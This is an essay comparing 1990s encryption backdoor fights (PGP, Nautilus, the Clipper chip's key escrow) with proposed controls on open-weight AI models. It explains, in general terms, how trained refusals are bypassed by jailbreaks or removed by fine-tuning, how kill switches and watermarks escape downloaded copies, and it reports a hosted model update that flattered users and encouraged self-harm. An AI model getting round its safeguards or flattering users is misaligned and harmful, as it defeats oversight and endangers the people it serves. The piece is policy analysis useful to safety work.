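# Open-weight AI models and government-mandated controls: the encryption precedent

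## Encryption backdoors, model weights and built-in controls

A law requiring every powerful AI model to have a shutdown switch might be pointless if even one model without the switch were free to download. Governments faced a similar problem with encryption in the 1990s. American officials wanted encryption products to include a way in for police and intelligence agencies, but programmers gave away software that had none, such as PGP and Nautilus. This tactic, pre-emptive release, means publishing a tool without a control so that a proposed control cannot reach everyone.

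A similar mandate for AI is already before Congress. Rep. Ted Lieu is a sponsor of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their models. The bill as written does not cover downloadable models, which are "a difficult problem", Lieu said in an interview that his office posted as *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

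How useful a switch is depends on its purpose. If a company's own model has started breaking into other firms' computers, the company needs to be able to stop it, whether or not other models have a switch. A switch meant to deny dangerous help to anyone who looks for it is less useful, because that person needs only one capable model without a switch. Wiretap access had the same weakness, since the people the police most wanted to overhear also had the most reason to choose a program that didn't allow it.

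### Encryption, keys and backdoors

Encryption turns a readable message into one that looks like noise. It uses a procedure called a cipher, which anyone may know, and a key, a number that only some people have. In older systems, the sender and recipient share one key and have to agree on it in secret beforehand. Public-key systems, which date from the 1970s, use a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. Strangers can therefore write to each other securely without first exchanging a secret, which did much to make encryption practical for ordinary people.

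An eavesdropper can do little better against a well-designed cipher than try keys one after another. A key of *n* binary digits, or bits, has 2ⁿ possible values, so each added bit doubles the work. The standard American cipher of the 1970s had a 56-bit key, which has about 7 × 10¹⁶ possible values, and by the late 1990s a purpose-built machine could search them all. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸. A machine that could try every 56-bit key in one second would need about 150 trillion years to try every 128-bit key.

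A wiretap on a conversation encrypted this way records noise, so a government that wants the words needs another way to get them. One option is a backdoor, a means of reaching the contents that is designed into the product and does not depend on the user's cooperation. A backdoor may be a secret flaw in the cipher or a publicly known arrangement, of which key escrow is the main example.

Under key escrow somebody makes a copy of each key, or of the information needed to rebuild it, and deposits the copy with a holder. The holder releases it when an investigator presents legal authority, typically a wiretap order. The word is slightly misleading, since in ordinary escrow a third party guards something for the benefit of both sides of a bargain, and here the main beneficiary is the government. (A firm whose employee has lost a key might be glad of the copy too.)

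Any such scheme has to settle who holds the keys and when they must release them. The holder could be a government agency or a private company, but a cautious designer may not want to trust either one alone and can split the key instead. If the key is a string of binary digits, *k*, the manufacturer generates a random string *a* of the same length and computes *b* = *k* ⊕ *a*, where ⊕ compares two strings digit by digit and gives 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. One agency stores *a* and another stores *b*. Either string alone reveals nothing about *k*, but *a* ⊕ *b* equals *k*. The condition for release is harder to engineer. Splitting the key means that the two agencies have to act together, but it can't ensure that the warrant they act on is genuine or wise, so that part of the protection depends on law and on the people who run the agencies.

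Escrow also works only for products whose keys have been deposited. If two people use a program without escrowed keys, a valid warrant won't produce a key, because no office holds one.

### Weights, training and running

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots is physically a very long list of numbers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes a network of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a strength called a weight. In the textbook version, a unit takes in numbers *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on from the units before it, multiplies each by its weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function: *y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …). A network with many layers of these units can output the next word of a sentence, and what it has learned is stored in its weights.

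Training sets the weights. The developer starts with more or less random weights, feeds in examples, measures how wrong the output is, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In symbols, *w* becomes *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the error and η is a small number that sets the step size. Bengio and colleagues write that the first and largest stage uses billions or trillions of examples and runs on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. They put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Later stages are much smaller. Fine-tuning, for instance, trains a finished model further on a small amount of data to change how it behaves.

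Running a model, which engineers call inference, does not change its weights. A computer passes the user's text through the network and returns the result. This requires the weights, suitable hardware and a comparatively small program to do the arithmetic, but not the training data or any contact with the developer.

Control over a model depends on who has its weights. A hosted model's weights stay on the company's servers, and users send text in and get text back. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the weights. Bengio and colleagues describe a range of arrangements, from models that no outsider can access, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to downloadable weights and finally releases that also include the training code and data. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the company's machines, so customers can make some changes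 while the company can still monitor what they do.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an open-weight model close to the frontier, meaning the highest general capability available at the time. It was released on July 27, 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI hardware. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the document that accompanies the download, reports that the model has 2.8 trillion weights and uses about 104 billion of them at any one step. Moonshot stores the weights at roughly four bits each, for a total of about 1.5 terabytes. That would fit on a consumer hard drive, although running the model takes far more powerful equipment.

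Moonshot AI also sells access to Kimi K3 on its own servers. "Hosted" and "open-weight" describe ways to access a model, and the same model can be available both ways. Moonshot can close the account of someone who misuses its service, but it can't cut off a copy running on someone else's machine.

People often call these models "open source", but the term is loose in a way that matters when comparing them with encryption software. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that open source traditionally means publishing the code, data and methods, whereas many "open" AI releases contain the weights and withhold the rest. Outsiders can use and modify such a model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. No one can look through 2.8 trillion numbers and see what the model will refuse to do, or what somebody has hidden in it, the way a competent programmer can read an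 encryption program's source code to look for a backdoor.

### Where an AI control sits

When an AI model is released, where a control is located matters more than what it does. Some controls are in the weights, others are in the software and business around the weights, and a few are marks on the model's output.

The most familiar control inside the weights is a trained refusal. Developers have people rate the model's answers and train it towards the ones that get good ratings, which teaches it, among other things, to decline requests for help with a crime. They also test it with trick prompts known as jailbreaks and train it to refuse those too. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as everything else the model can do. It suppresses an ability without deleting it, so a clever prompt can sometimes bring the ability back.

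A deeper control is to remove texts on subjects such as dangerous virology before training begins, so that the model has much less knowledge to suppress. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the attempts so far, which have had promising but mixed results. Filtering has substantially reduced what models know about biological risks, and one method used less than 1% as much computing as the training itself, though it also removed many harmless documents. In another study, the filtering applied to OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering seems to work better on entire fields of science than on tendencies such as rudeness or on very narrow topics. Hacking may be an especially awkward case, since attackers and defenders rely on largely the same knowledge.

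Controls around the weights are those a company can apply because it runs the model itself. It can filter inputs and outputs, monitor for patterns of misuse, suspend accounts, or withdraw the model. These controls can be intrusive. When Moonshot AI compared Kimi K3 with its rivals on 80 programming tasks, some of them about cybersecurity, 10 triggered what Moonshot calls the "cyber guard" on OpenAI's hosted GPT-5.6 Sol and were refused.

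A developer can withdraw a hosted model very quickly. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive barring all foreign nationals from two of its hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. As Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, the company could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. It did so although its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes the reasons for the order, which concerned a suspected way around a model's safeguards.

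A downloaded model has nothing comparable. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. An April 2025 update to the hosted model GPT-4o turned out to flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. OpenAI could not do the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded more than 3 million times a month. It could stop offering the file, but existing copies would keep working. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, which is useful to well-meaning businesses, but anyone who doesn't want the filter can choose not to run it.

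Marking a model's output helps people find out afterwards that a text or picture came from an AI system, but it prevents nothing directly. A watermark in an image is a faint pattern across the pixels, and in text it is a slight bias in the choice of words. One well-known method uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two new halves for each word, and biases the model towards choosing from one of them. In a 200-word passage by a human author, about 100 words, give or take 7, would come from the favoured halves. A count of 150 would be very unlikely to occur by chance, and anyone with the secret key can check the count. Paraphrasing weakens the signal, and Bengio and colleagues note that people can forge watermarks as well as remove them. In this method, the program that runs the model also adds the bias outside the weights, so a person with a private copy can leave that step out.

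### What comes with the download

PGP had no key escrow, so its users had no built-in control to remove. An open-weight model usually comes with some controls, because its developer trained it to refuse certain requests and may have filtered its training data. Removing these controls takes work. Bengio and colleagues expect that many users will have neither the skill nor the motive to do it, but worry about the determined minority who have both. Casper and colleagues doubt that any safeguard can survive enough fine-tuning, and think the realistic aim is to make removal difficult.

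The comparison with PGP is much closer for a shutdown switch. The switch is on the servers, not in the model file, so a downloaded copy escapes it without any tampering. A mandate for trained refusals would work better, at least for a while, because an unmodified copy still refuses. But a developer can publish a model that never had refusal training, which would be a true counterpart of PGP. Someone else can also strip the refusals from an existing model and post the result, so that others can download it without having to remove anything themselves.

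## How PGP and Nautilus were released against government backdoors

A bill in the U.S. Senate prompted Phil Zimmermann, a software consultant in Boulder, Colorado, to finish an encryption program he had been working on for several years. He gave the program away in June 1991 as Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, mainly for encrypting e-mail. In May 1995 three programmers on the West Coast gave away Nautilus, which encrypted phone calls, to oppose the Clipper chip, the government's own encryption device with wiretap access built in. No law stopped Americans from using strong encryption within the United States. The clause in the Senate bill that alarmed Zimmermann wasn't binding, and Clipper was voluntary for private buyers, so these programmers were acting against what the government might require later.

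### The clause in Senate Bill 266

Senator Joseph Biden introduced the bill, S.266, on January 24, 1991, according to the Congressional Record's index. It dealt with terrorism, and its section on access to communications was a single sentence. According to the text kept by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, that sentence declared it "the sense of Congress" that communications companies and the makers of their equipment "shall ensure" that officials with proper legal authority could get the "plain text contents" of any speech or data their systems carried. Plain text here means the message before encryption.

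Despite the words "shall ensure," the clause only states an opinion. As a "sense of Congress" provision, it created no legal duty, so a manufacturer could have ignored it without breaking any law. According to the official explanation in the Congressional Record, which EFF keeps alongside the clause, the section would leave wiretap law as it was and "encourages" companies to design equipment that police can tap. One reason was that agencies expected to spend tens of millions of dollars developing their own interception equipment if the companies didn't help.

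Many readers missed the distinction. In *My Secret Life with Phil Zimmermann*, Simson Garfinkel, a journalist who wrote a book about PGP, recalls that people took the sentence for a ban on any encryption that the FBI couldn't break. Zimmermann, who had seen a report on the bill in the New York Times of April 17, was more careful. In the manual for his first release, *PGP User's Guide* (Zimmermann, 1991), he called the clause a "nonbinding resolution". He worried that if it "became real law", manufacturers would have to put "trap doors" in their products. He guessed fairly well where policy was heading. The Clipper chip came two years later, and in 1994 Congress passed a binding law that made telephone companies keep their networks open to wiretaps.

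Zimmermann also argued that a trap door would hurt ordinary people most. He wrote in the manual that spy agencies, big drug traffickers and oil companies already had good encryption, while ordinary people and grassroots political groups mostly did not. "If privacy is outlawed," he wrote, "only outlaws will have privacy." The argument is a good one about rich and well-organised criminals, but it is weaker about ordinary criminals, who by the same reasoning had no comparable encryption until somebody gave it to them.

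### PGP's release

Seven weeks passed between the newspaper report and the release. In *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2001) recalls missing five mortgage payments while he finished the program. A week before the release, he learned that several large companies were backing a rival standard, Privacy Enhanced Mail. He expected it to crush PGP and briefly thought of giving up. He continued because he had already come a long way and thought his design protected users better than the rival, which relied on the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 56-bit American cipher he considered too weak.

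PGP generates a pair of keys on each user's own computer, using the timing of keystrokes as a source of random numbers. To encrypt a message *M*, it creates a session key *K* for that message alone, encrypts *M* with *K* using a fast conventional cipher, and then encrypts *K* with the recipient's public key. It uses both methods because public-key encryption is too slow for long messages. The recipient receives both results, uses the private key to recover *K*, and then uses *K* to recover *M*. A pass phrase protects the private key, and a user who forgets the phrase cannot get another copy from anyone.

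On June 5, 1991, Zimmermann sent PGP to two friends, Allan Hoeltje and Kelly Goen. Hoeltje posted it to Peacenet, an online service for peace campaigners and other grassroots groups, which activists worldwide could reach. Goen uploaded it to many bulletin boards, computers that people dialled by modem to exchange files. He also posted it to Usenet, a system of discussion groups in which each computer passed new postings on to others. At Zimmermann's request, Goen marked the Usenet posting "US only". The label was only advice to readers and made little difference to how Usenet spread the file, but Zimmermann thought it controlled where the posting went. He had never posted to a newsgroup and later admitted that he'd had no clear idea what one was.

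Users did much of the distribution. In the manual, Zimmermann asked them to give PGP to all their friends and upload it to as many bulletin boards as possible. He charged nothing, partly because selling it would have required a licence fee for RSA, the patented public-key method it used, but more because a free program would reach far more people. The source code was also free, under a licence that let others modify and redistribute the program. He added that he would not export PGP illegally and took no responsibility for anyone who did. The manual also appears, as Phil's Pretty Good Software's *Pretty Good Privacy* (1991), on a shareware CD-ROM called Black Box 4, so PGP also spread on disc, where labels on network postings could not affect it.

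It is unclear how much Zimmermann wanted PGP to stay in the United States. In *Dubois' correspondence*, his lawyer, Philip Dubois, maintained in 1995 that Zimmermann had meant it for U.S. citizens and that the measures to keep it in the country "proved ineffective". But in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2021) writes that he had wanted it to spread worldwide, especially to people who needed protection from their own governments, and had kept quiet about this because it would have helped a prosecutor prove intent. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. If Zimmermann believed that the "US only" label worked, he was asking Goen to keep PGP from the people he most wanted to have it.

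The first version also had a serious flaw. Its fast conventional cipher, Bass-O-Matic, was Zimmermann's own invention and turned out to be insecure, so anyone who trusted PGP 1.0 with a dangerous secret was taking a bigger risk than they knew. Zimmermann had reason to be wary of home-made encryption. His manual has a chapter on its dangers, in which he admits that a scheme he had been proud of at college later turned up in textbooks as a simple code-breaking exercise.

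Because the source code was public, other people could fix it. Volunteers wrote to Zimmermann from around the world, and some came in person. *Zimmermann's PGP* (1993), a newspaper-style profile, describes a Toronto college student, Colin Plumb, sleeping on a mattress in the room where Zimmermann kept his computers. In September 1992 the group released PGP 2.0, which replaced Bass-O-Matic with an established cipher, IDEA. It ran on several kinds of computer besides the PC, came in about ten languages, and let users vouch for one another's public keys. Zimmermann says that Robert Morris, a retired official of the National Security Agency (NSA), told him in 2004 that the agency had worried especially about the source code, because it would show many people how to write strong encryption software. This account rests on Zimmermann's memory of the conversation, but it makes sense, because programmers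 would have kept what they learned from the code even if PGP had been withdrawn.

Zimmermann could no longer withdraw PGP, as a patent dispute showed. RSA Data Security, which licensed the RSA method, sent lawyers' letters to universities and online services demanding that they remove the program. Zimmermann promised to stop distributing it, but it kept spreading. In March 1993, at a conference in California, he took Garfinkel to a hotel room, where another man handed over a floppy disk with the program on it. "Technically, what we are doing is illegal," Zimmermann told Garfinkel. MIT, which owned the patent, eventually made PGP legitimate by replacing Zimmermann's version of the RSA routines with ones that RSA Data Security had released for non-commercial use.

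### The export investigation

American law classed strong encryption as a munition, and exporting it without a State Department licence was a felony. The U.S. Customs Service took an interest in PGP soon after version 2.0 appeared, and in 1993 the government opened a criminal investigation of Zimmermann. In *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, a statement for another programmer's lawsuit over the export rules, he says that Customs officers detained him at Dulles airport, near Washington, in November 1994 on his way home from a speaking tour and questioned him without a lawyer. Dubois put the maximum penalty at ten years in prison and a fine of $1 million. Weise (1996) reported in *U.S. Attorney Won't Prosecute Author of Computer Encryption Program* that Zimmermann would have faced 51 months.

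No court had decided whether posting a program on the Internet counted as exporting it. Zimmermann had not uploaded the files himself, but Dubois didn't want to rest the defence on that or blame anyone else. Dubois argued instead that prosecutors would be trying to create a new rule through a criminal trial, when such rules should come from legislators. Critics of the case also pointed out that the same code could legally be exported in a printed book.

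On January 11, 1996, the government dropped the case. Dubois, a defence lawyer, published the prosecutors' announcement the next day in a *News Release* (Dubois, 1996). The prosecutors had decided not to charge anyone over the 1991 Usenet posting, and they gave no reasons. The investigation had also covered a second person, whom the defence lawyers refused to name. Dubois guessed that Zimmermann might not have broken the law, or that the government feared losing over what counted as an export, or even having a court strike down the export rules. The prosecutor, William Keane, stressed that the law had not changed, as The Irish Times reported in *Zimmermann case dropped*.

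The investigation came much too late to stop PGP, and Zimmermann thinks the publicity helped the program. The investigation may have worked better as a warning. Garfinkel told Weise he thought the government wanted to avoid the embarrassment of a trial while keeping everyone scared. When the Nautilus programmers released their software in 1995, while Zimmermann was still under investigation, they took more trouble than Zimmermann did to keep it inside the United States.

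### A call on a Clipper telephone

In April 1993, while its investigators were looking into PGP, the government proposed its own encryption product. It was a response to a device AT&T had announced in 1992 that would encrypt ordinary phone calls with DES. Blaze (2011), then a young cryptographer at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that officials worried criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps. The NSA hurriedly designed an alternative, and the government persuaded AT&T to use it instead. AT&T recalled the DES version and replaced it with one containing the Clipper chip, which combined a strong cipher with key escrow.

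AT&T's device was a box about the size of a paperback that the customer connected between the telephone and its handset. Both people on a call needed one. To begin a private conversation, one of them pressed a large red button, according to *Big Brother Calling*, a magazine article on the device. The button worked only after many earlier steps, which began in the factory.

The manufacturer permanently wrote three things into each chip: a serial number *s*, a secret unit key *U* unique to that chip, and a family key *F* shared by all compatible chips. Two escrow agencies each kept one share of the unit key. These steps come from Blaze and from a U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) description that Stewart (1993) forwarded to a mailing list in *clip.txt on NIST ftp*. A programmed chip cost $26.

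When somebody pressed the button, the two boxes agreed on a session key *K* for that call. They used a public-key method that keeps the key secret even if an eavesdropper hears everything the boxes exchange. Each box then showed four characters computed from the key. The two speakers could read these to each other, and if they matched, nobody was in the middle of the line impersonating each speaker to the other.

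The chip then prepared a copy of the session key for the government. It encrypted *K* with the unit key, attached the serial number and a check pattern *c*, and encrypted the whole package again with the family key. If E with a subscript means encryption under that key, the result was

*L* = E_F( E_U(*K*), *s*, *c* )

This was the law enforcement access field, a block of 128 bits, 80 of which held the encrypted session key. (NIST's early description divides the rest into 25 bits of serial number and 23 of check pattern, while Blaze gives 32 and 16.) The calling chip sent the field to the chip at the other end, which would not decrypt anything until it received a field that passed its checks. Both boxes then digitized speech and encrypted it with Skipjack, an 80-bit cipher that the NSA had designed and kept secret.

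An agent listening in would hear only noise but would also record *L*. With the family key, the agent could decrypt the outer layer and read the serial number. The agent would then have to present that number and legal authority, such as a court order for the wiretap, to the two escrow agencies. Each agency would return its share, and the two shares combined would give the unit key *U*. The agent could use *U* to decrypt the session key, and then use the session key to decrypt the conversation. All of this could be done without breaking Skipjack, so a stronger cipher would not have affected the government's access.

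A PGP message also carries its session key in encrypted form, but only the recipient can open it. Clipper sent a second copy that the government could open. Each chip's unit key also stayed the same from call to call, so agents who had obtained it for one call could read any other call for which they had that chip's access field. Only the rules for releasing and using keys, which the Justice Department set out in February 1994, could limit this. Blaze found in 1994 that a flaw in the design let a user keep the encryption while defeating the government's access.

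### Voluntary, with incentives

Clipper was a voluntary standard for private users, and Americans remained free to use any other encryption within the United States. Raymond Kammer, NIST's deputy director, told two congressional committees in May 1994 that the government did not intend to make Clipper compulsory, according to the summary in EFF's index of Clipper documents.

The government used its purchasing and its export rules to promote the Clipper chip. It agreed to buy a significant number of AT&T's Clipper devices. The export rules mattered more to other manufacturers. They could sell strong encryption without escrow freely in the United States but had little hope of a licence to export it, whereas products with the Clipper chip were to be exportable. A firm that wanted to sell the same product everywhere therefore had a good commercial reason to choose escrow.

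Neither incentive meant much to Zimmermann, who was giving his software away. He had no government contract to hope for or foreign sales to lose. He could still go to prison under the export law, but that punishment would come after the release and would not recall the program.

There was also a hint that Clipper might not stay voluntary. When a reporter asked FBI director Louis Freeh about Clipper in 1994, he replied that he would have to ask for legislation if the public did not accept it and other encryption shut out the FBI's wiretaps. Zimmermann quotes this as a sign of what was coming in *Why I Wrote PGP*, an essay he updated in 1999. He argues that outlawing other encryption was the logical next step if Clipper was to be completely effective. His argument seems sound, since criminals had the most reason to choose something else.

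### Nautilus

In 1993, free software could encrypt e-mail, but encrypting a phone call still required a special device. Bill Dorsey, Pat Mullarky and Paul Rubin set out to change that. Dorsey, the lead programmer, and Rubin were software engineers in California, and Mullarky was a hardware engineer in Washington State. On May 10, 1995, the day they released their program, Garfinkel (1995) called it a "pre-emptive strike" in *Programmers foil wiretaps*, a front-page story in the San Jose Mercury News. The programmers named it Nautilus after Captain Nemo's submarine, which sinks ships in Jules Verne's novel, because they hoped the program would sink Clipper.

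To use Nautilus, two people each needed a copy of the program, an IBM-compatible PC with a Sound Blaster card, and a fast modem. They also had to agree beforehand on a pass phrase, a series of words from which the program made the encryption key. After both typed it in, one person had their computer place the call and the other had theirs answer. The computers digitised, compressed and encrypted each speaker's voice, then sent it over the ordinary phone line. The ciphers included triple-DES, which applies DES three times and which experts widely believed to be unbreakable. Only one person could talk at a time, while pressing a key, much as on a two-way radio.

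Using Nautilus was clumsier than using a telephone, but the software was free. AT&T's Clipper device cost $1,100, according to Garfinkel's newspaper story, or $1,295, according to a short item he wrote for *Wired* the same year, and a private conversation required two of them. Rubin emphasized that Nautilus needed only ordinary PCs and no expensive special hardware. This was true for people who already had PCs, but for a household without a computer, the AT&T device was surely simpler to buy and probably easy to learn.

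Mullarky, one of the developers of Nautilus, told the Associated Press that they were trying "to give the general public the idea they can do something about" what he saw as an attempt to impose wartime security on a country at peace. *New Software Beats Telephone Tapping* (Ortiz, 2012), a repost of that May 1995 story, describes Nautilus as a way around Clipper and other measures that the police wanted. Dorsey also mentioned the threat of foreign governments tapping the phones of American high-tech firms.

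One of those other measures, a law Congress had passed in the autumn of 1994, was binding. It set aside $500 million over three years for equipment that would let police tap telephone and cellular networks. Freeh had argued that without the law the FBI would very soon be unable to carry out any wiretaps. Nautilus didn't interfere with the wiretapping equipment. It encrypted the voice on the caller's computer before the signal reached the telephone company, so the company could comply fully and still give police a signal they couldn't understand. The law required companies to make calls tappable, but callers were free to encrypt them.

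The FBI's first response was mild. Spokesmen told Ortiz that they didn't know the program and had no immediate comment. Jim Kallstrom, who ran the bureau's New York field office, told Garfinkel that Nautilus would certainly benefit many citizens, but he hoped people clever enough to write it would also work on ways to protect conversations while still accommodating law enforcement. He was asking the developers for something like Clipper, which they had just written Nautilus to defeat.

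Rubin thought the request was pointless because no one would be able to keep a program like Nautilus from people who wanted it. He said it had been a challenge to write but "isn't rocket science". The developers had assembled much of it from parts already on the Internet, and he expected the telephone features Microsoft was planning for Windows 95 to make similar programs even easier to write.

In August 1995, MIT's *PGPfone (BETA TEST) is released* (1995) announced a secure-phone program for the Macintosh. That same month John Walker, an American-born programmer living in Switzerland, put an encrypting version of his own phone program, Speak Freely, into the public domain. Gilmore (1995), in *John Walker releases encrypting Speak Freely/Netfone*, observed that American export rules did not apply to him there.

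Gene Spafford, a computer security expert at Purdue University, had a different objection. He told Garfinkel that encryption would not come into wide use until it was "built into the phones". This is compatible with Rubin's point, which was about people who wanted encryption badly enough to go and find it. Spafford was talking about everyone else, most of whom would never buy a sound card and agree on a pass phrase to make a phone call. A careful drug dealer with a PC could escape the wiretap, but the police could still tap most calls as long as most people used ordinary phones.

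Zimmermann needed Spafford's kind of success as well as Rubin's, because a few thousand enthusiasts can keep a program in existence but are not much of an obstacle to a government that wants to ban it. His PGP manual compared encryption to the envelope. If most people sent their letters on postcards, anyone who used an envelope would look suspicious, but since nearly everyone uses envelopes, nobody does. He hoped that e-mail encryption would become just as ordinary, and thought that the more people used it, the harder it would be for the government to make it a crime. This is what he meant when he said in his court declaration that he gave PGP away "to inoculate the body politic".

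### Who got the programs, and who used them

PGP could spread more easily than Nautilus. A PGP user could look up a stranger's public key and send a message that the recipient could read a week later on a different type of computer. Nautilus required two people with compatible equipment to be at their machines at the same time, and at first they also had to agree on a secret in advance. Version 1.5, released in 1996, removed the need for a prearranged secret by having the two computers generate a shared key by default. Its Unix versions could also make calls over a computer network. Dorsey, Rubin, Fingerhut and colleagues (1996) acknowledged in *Announcing Nautilus 1.5* that the new version would not work with older ones, a real drawback for a program that both people on a call needed to have.

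Both programs were free, and Nautilus 1.5 also came with full source code so that outsiders could check its security. Both were officially for Americans only. Zimmermann's friend had labeled a PGP posting accordingly, while the Nautilus developers used two download sites that restricted access from abroad. One site kept the program in a directory called "I_will_not_export". The developers disliked the export law but said they had to obey it, and told users to export the program at their own risk. It is doubtful that such precautions achieved much. Dubois wrote in 1995 that MIT's measures to keep the then-current version of PGP in the country had failed, just as Zimmermann's had.

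There is much more evidence of people using PGP. By 1993 Zimmermann had received thousands of pieces of fan mail, according to the profile that describes Plumb's visit. In his court declaration he named Amnesty International and the human-rights programme of the American Association for the Advancement of Science as users, and attached messages from human-rights workers, with their names removed for their safety. He also quoted an e-mail from a man in Latvia, sent in October 1993 on the day Boris Yeltsin's forces shelled the Russian parliament. The man wrote that PGP was now widespread "from Baltic to Far East" and would help democratic people if a dictatorship took over. In 2021 Zimmermann said that PGP had also helped evacuate 8,000 civilians during the war in Kosovo.

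Most of this evidence comes from Zimmermann, who was hardly neutral, and none of it counts users. Weise, a reporter with no stake in the matter, did write in 1996 that PGP was widely used. Zimmermann claimed that it had become the worldwide standard for encrypting e-mail, but that could have been true even if hardly anyone encrypted e-mail. The messages from human-rights workers better support a narrower claim, that PGP reached people in several countries who had serious reasons to fear eavesdropping.

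The evidence about Nautilus is mostly about its programmers, and the number of people who made phone calls with it is unknown. By 1996 the team had grown from three to six, and the program ran on Linux and Sun workstations as well as PCs. The *Nautilus* entry in the comp.speech FAQ, an online guide to speech technology, still gave download instructions that August, so people were evidently still working on the program and recommending it.

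## Why key escrow failed, and how much free software had to do with it

Zimmermann released PGP in 1991, and in 1999 the government announced that it would drop most of its limits on exporting strong encryption. In between, officials promoted escrowed encryption, then offered export licences in exchange for it, and some tried to make it compulsory. These efforts failed at different times and for somewhat different reasons, though short accounts tend to treat PGP's release as the cause of the 1999 announcement.

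### Few buyers for Clipper

The Clipper chip sold badly from the start. Blaze recalls that AT&T was the only company that ever built a full product around it. In his notes on a photograph of the device, *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, he adds that the government was the only major customer and left most of the units it bought unopened in storage for more than ten years. He blames both the escrow and the price.

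It is hard to tell how much escrow hurt sales of AT&T's phone encryption device, because AT&T had recalled the version without escrow and nobody could see whether it would have sold better. Free software doesn't explain the weak early sales, because PGP did not encrypt phone calls and Nautilus, which did, came about two years later.

The government continued to pursue the policy after the product failed. In July 1996 the White House proposed that private companies hold the keys instead of federal agencies, and it now called the scheme "key recovery". *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) notes in a footnote that the term "key escrow" had acquired a bad name.

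### What eleven participants remembered

Some of the people who made or fought the policy have since explained why they think it ended. Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, took four possible causes from earlier writing: the spread of public knowledge about cryptography, court challenges to the export rules, disagreement in Congress, and the technology industry's fear of losing foreign sales. They requested 55 interviews between October 2020 and March 2021. About 30% of the people they approached replied, and just over a fifth agreed. They held the interviews by video from January to March 2021 and asked everyone the same questions.

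The eleven people listed include Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel when the government announced Clipper; Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired President Clinton's committee on encryption; William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department; and Jim Bidzos, the head of RSA Data Security. Several privacy campaigners also took part.

Hardly any of them thought PGP had much effect. McConnell called it "background noise" in policy circles. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who advised the FBI and publicly defended Clipper, said it had no impact at all because it was far too hard for the average person to use. Mitch Kapor, a co-founder of EFF, agreed that it was hard to use and doubted that policy makers knew about it. Baker saw it as the beginning of something, but said that nobody at the time expected PGP itself to become dangerous. He and Bidzos both recalled that people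 in the government believed amateurs and small firms would make mistakes that the NSA could exploit.

The interviewees gave more weight to technical criticism of escrow. In May 1997 a group of well-known cryptographers, including inventors of public-key encryption, published a report arguing that key recovery on the scale the government wanted would be expensive, insecure and beyond what anyone knew how to build. Jim Dempsey, who worked for the campaign group that organised the report, said it stopped officials from claiming they knew what they were doing. None of the eleven interviewees singled out the flaw Blaze found in Clipper in 1994. Jarvis and Martin add that the flaw is unlikely to have ended the policy, since it was still active in 1997.

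The witnesses disagreed about how much the lawsuits mattered. Three challenges to the export rules were under way, with mixed results, when the policy lapsed. McConnell said that the papers his committee sent to the president never mentioned them as relevant to escrow. But Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said the rulings and public anger about privacy were the main drivers. He was also the only witness to deny that industry had much influence. Jarvis and Martin side with the majority and conclude that industry's argument about foreign sales most likely decided the matter and that the other three causes contributed much less.

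This evidence may not be fully reliable. Jarvis and Martin acknowledge that secrecy laws still bind some former officials, that people defend their own records, and that some perspectives may have been lost. The sample is also odd for this question because it includes nobody from Microsoft, which Baker described as the dominant lobbyist, and no official from the FBI, the policy's most determined supporter. Bidzos and a former lobbyist for software publishers were, in effect, assessing their own work.

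The interviewees were asked separately about industry, private cryptographers such as Zimmermann, and the court cases, but not about Congress, so their relative silence about Congress proves little. Their low opinion of PGP's influence is better evidence, because they were asked about Zimmermann and his program by name, and people on opposite sides of the original fight gave much the same answer, including Kapor, who had every reason to credit the free programmers.

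### The argument about foreign sales

Industry argued that foreign customers would not buy encryption to which the American government held a key, and that if American companies could not sell them anything better, somebody else would. In June 1993, two months after the Clipper announcement, the Software Publishers Association released a survey that found 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones. At least 48 of the foreign products used DES, which was too strong for ordinary export approval. The association also noted that anyone could get DES and PGP on the Internet.

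Some of the competition wasn't commercial. Phil Karn, an engineer who was suing the government over its export rules, told a House subcommittee about SSH, a program for controlling distant computers securely. Tatu Ylonen had written it in Finland and given away the source code. *Prepared Statement of Philip R Karn Jr* (Karn, 1997) cites Ylonen's estimate that hundreds of thousands of people, perhaps as many as a million, used SSH after two years, though he admitted that free copying made a precise count impossible.

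Baker thought the claim about foreign customers might have been wrong. A company could have escrowed the keys to products sold in Turkey with the Turkish authorities, for example, and some customers might have accepted that. But industry could win the argument without proving its claim because, as Baker told Jarvis and Martin, nobody looked closely and nobody was going to rely on the NSA for a market study.

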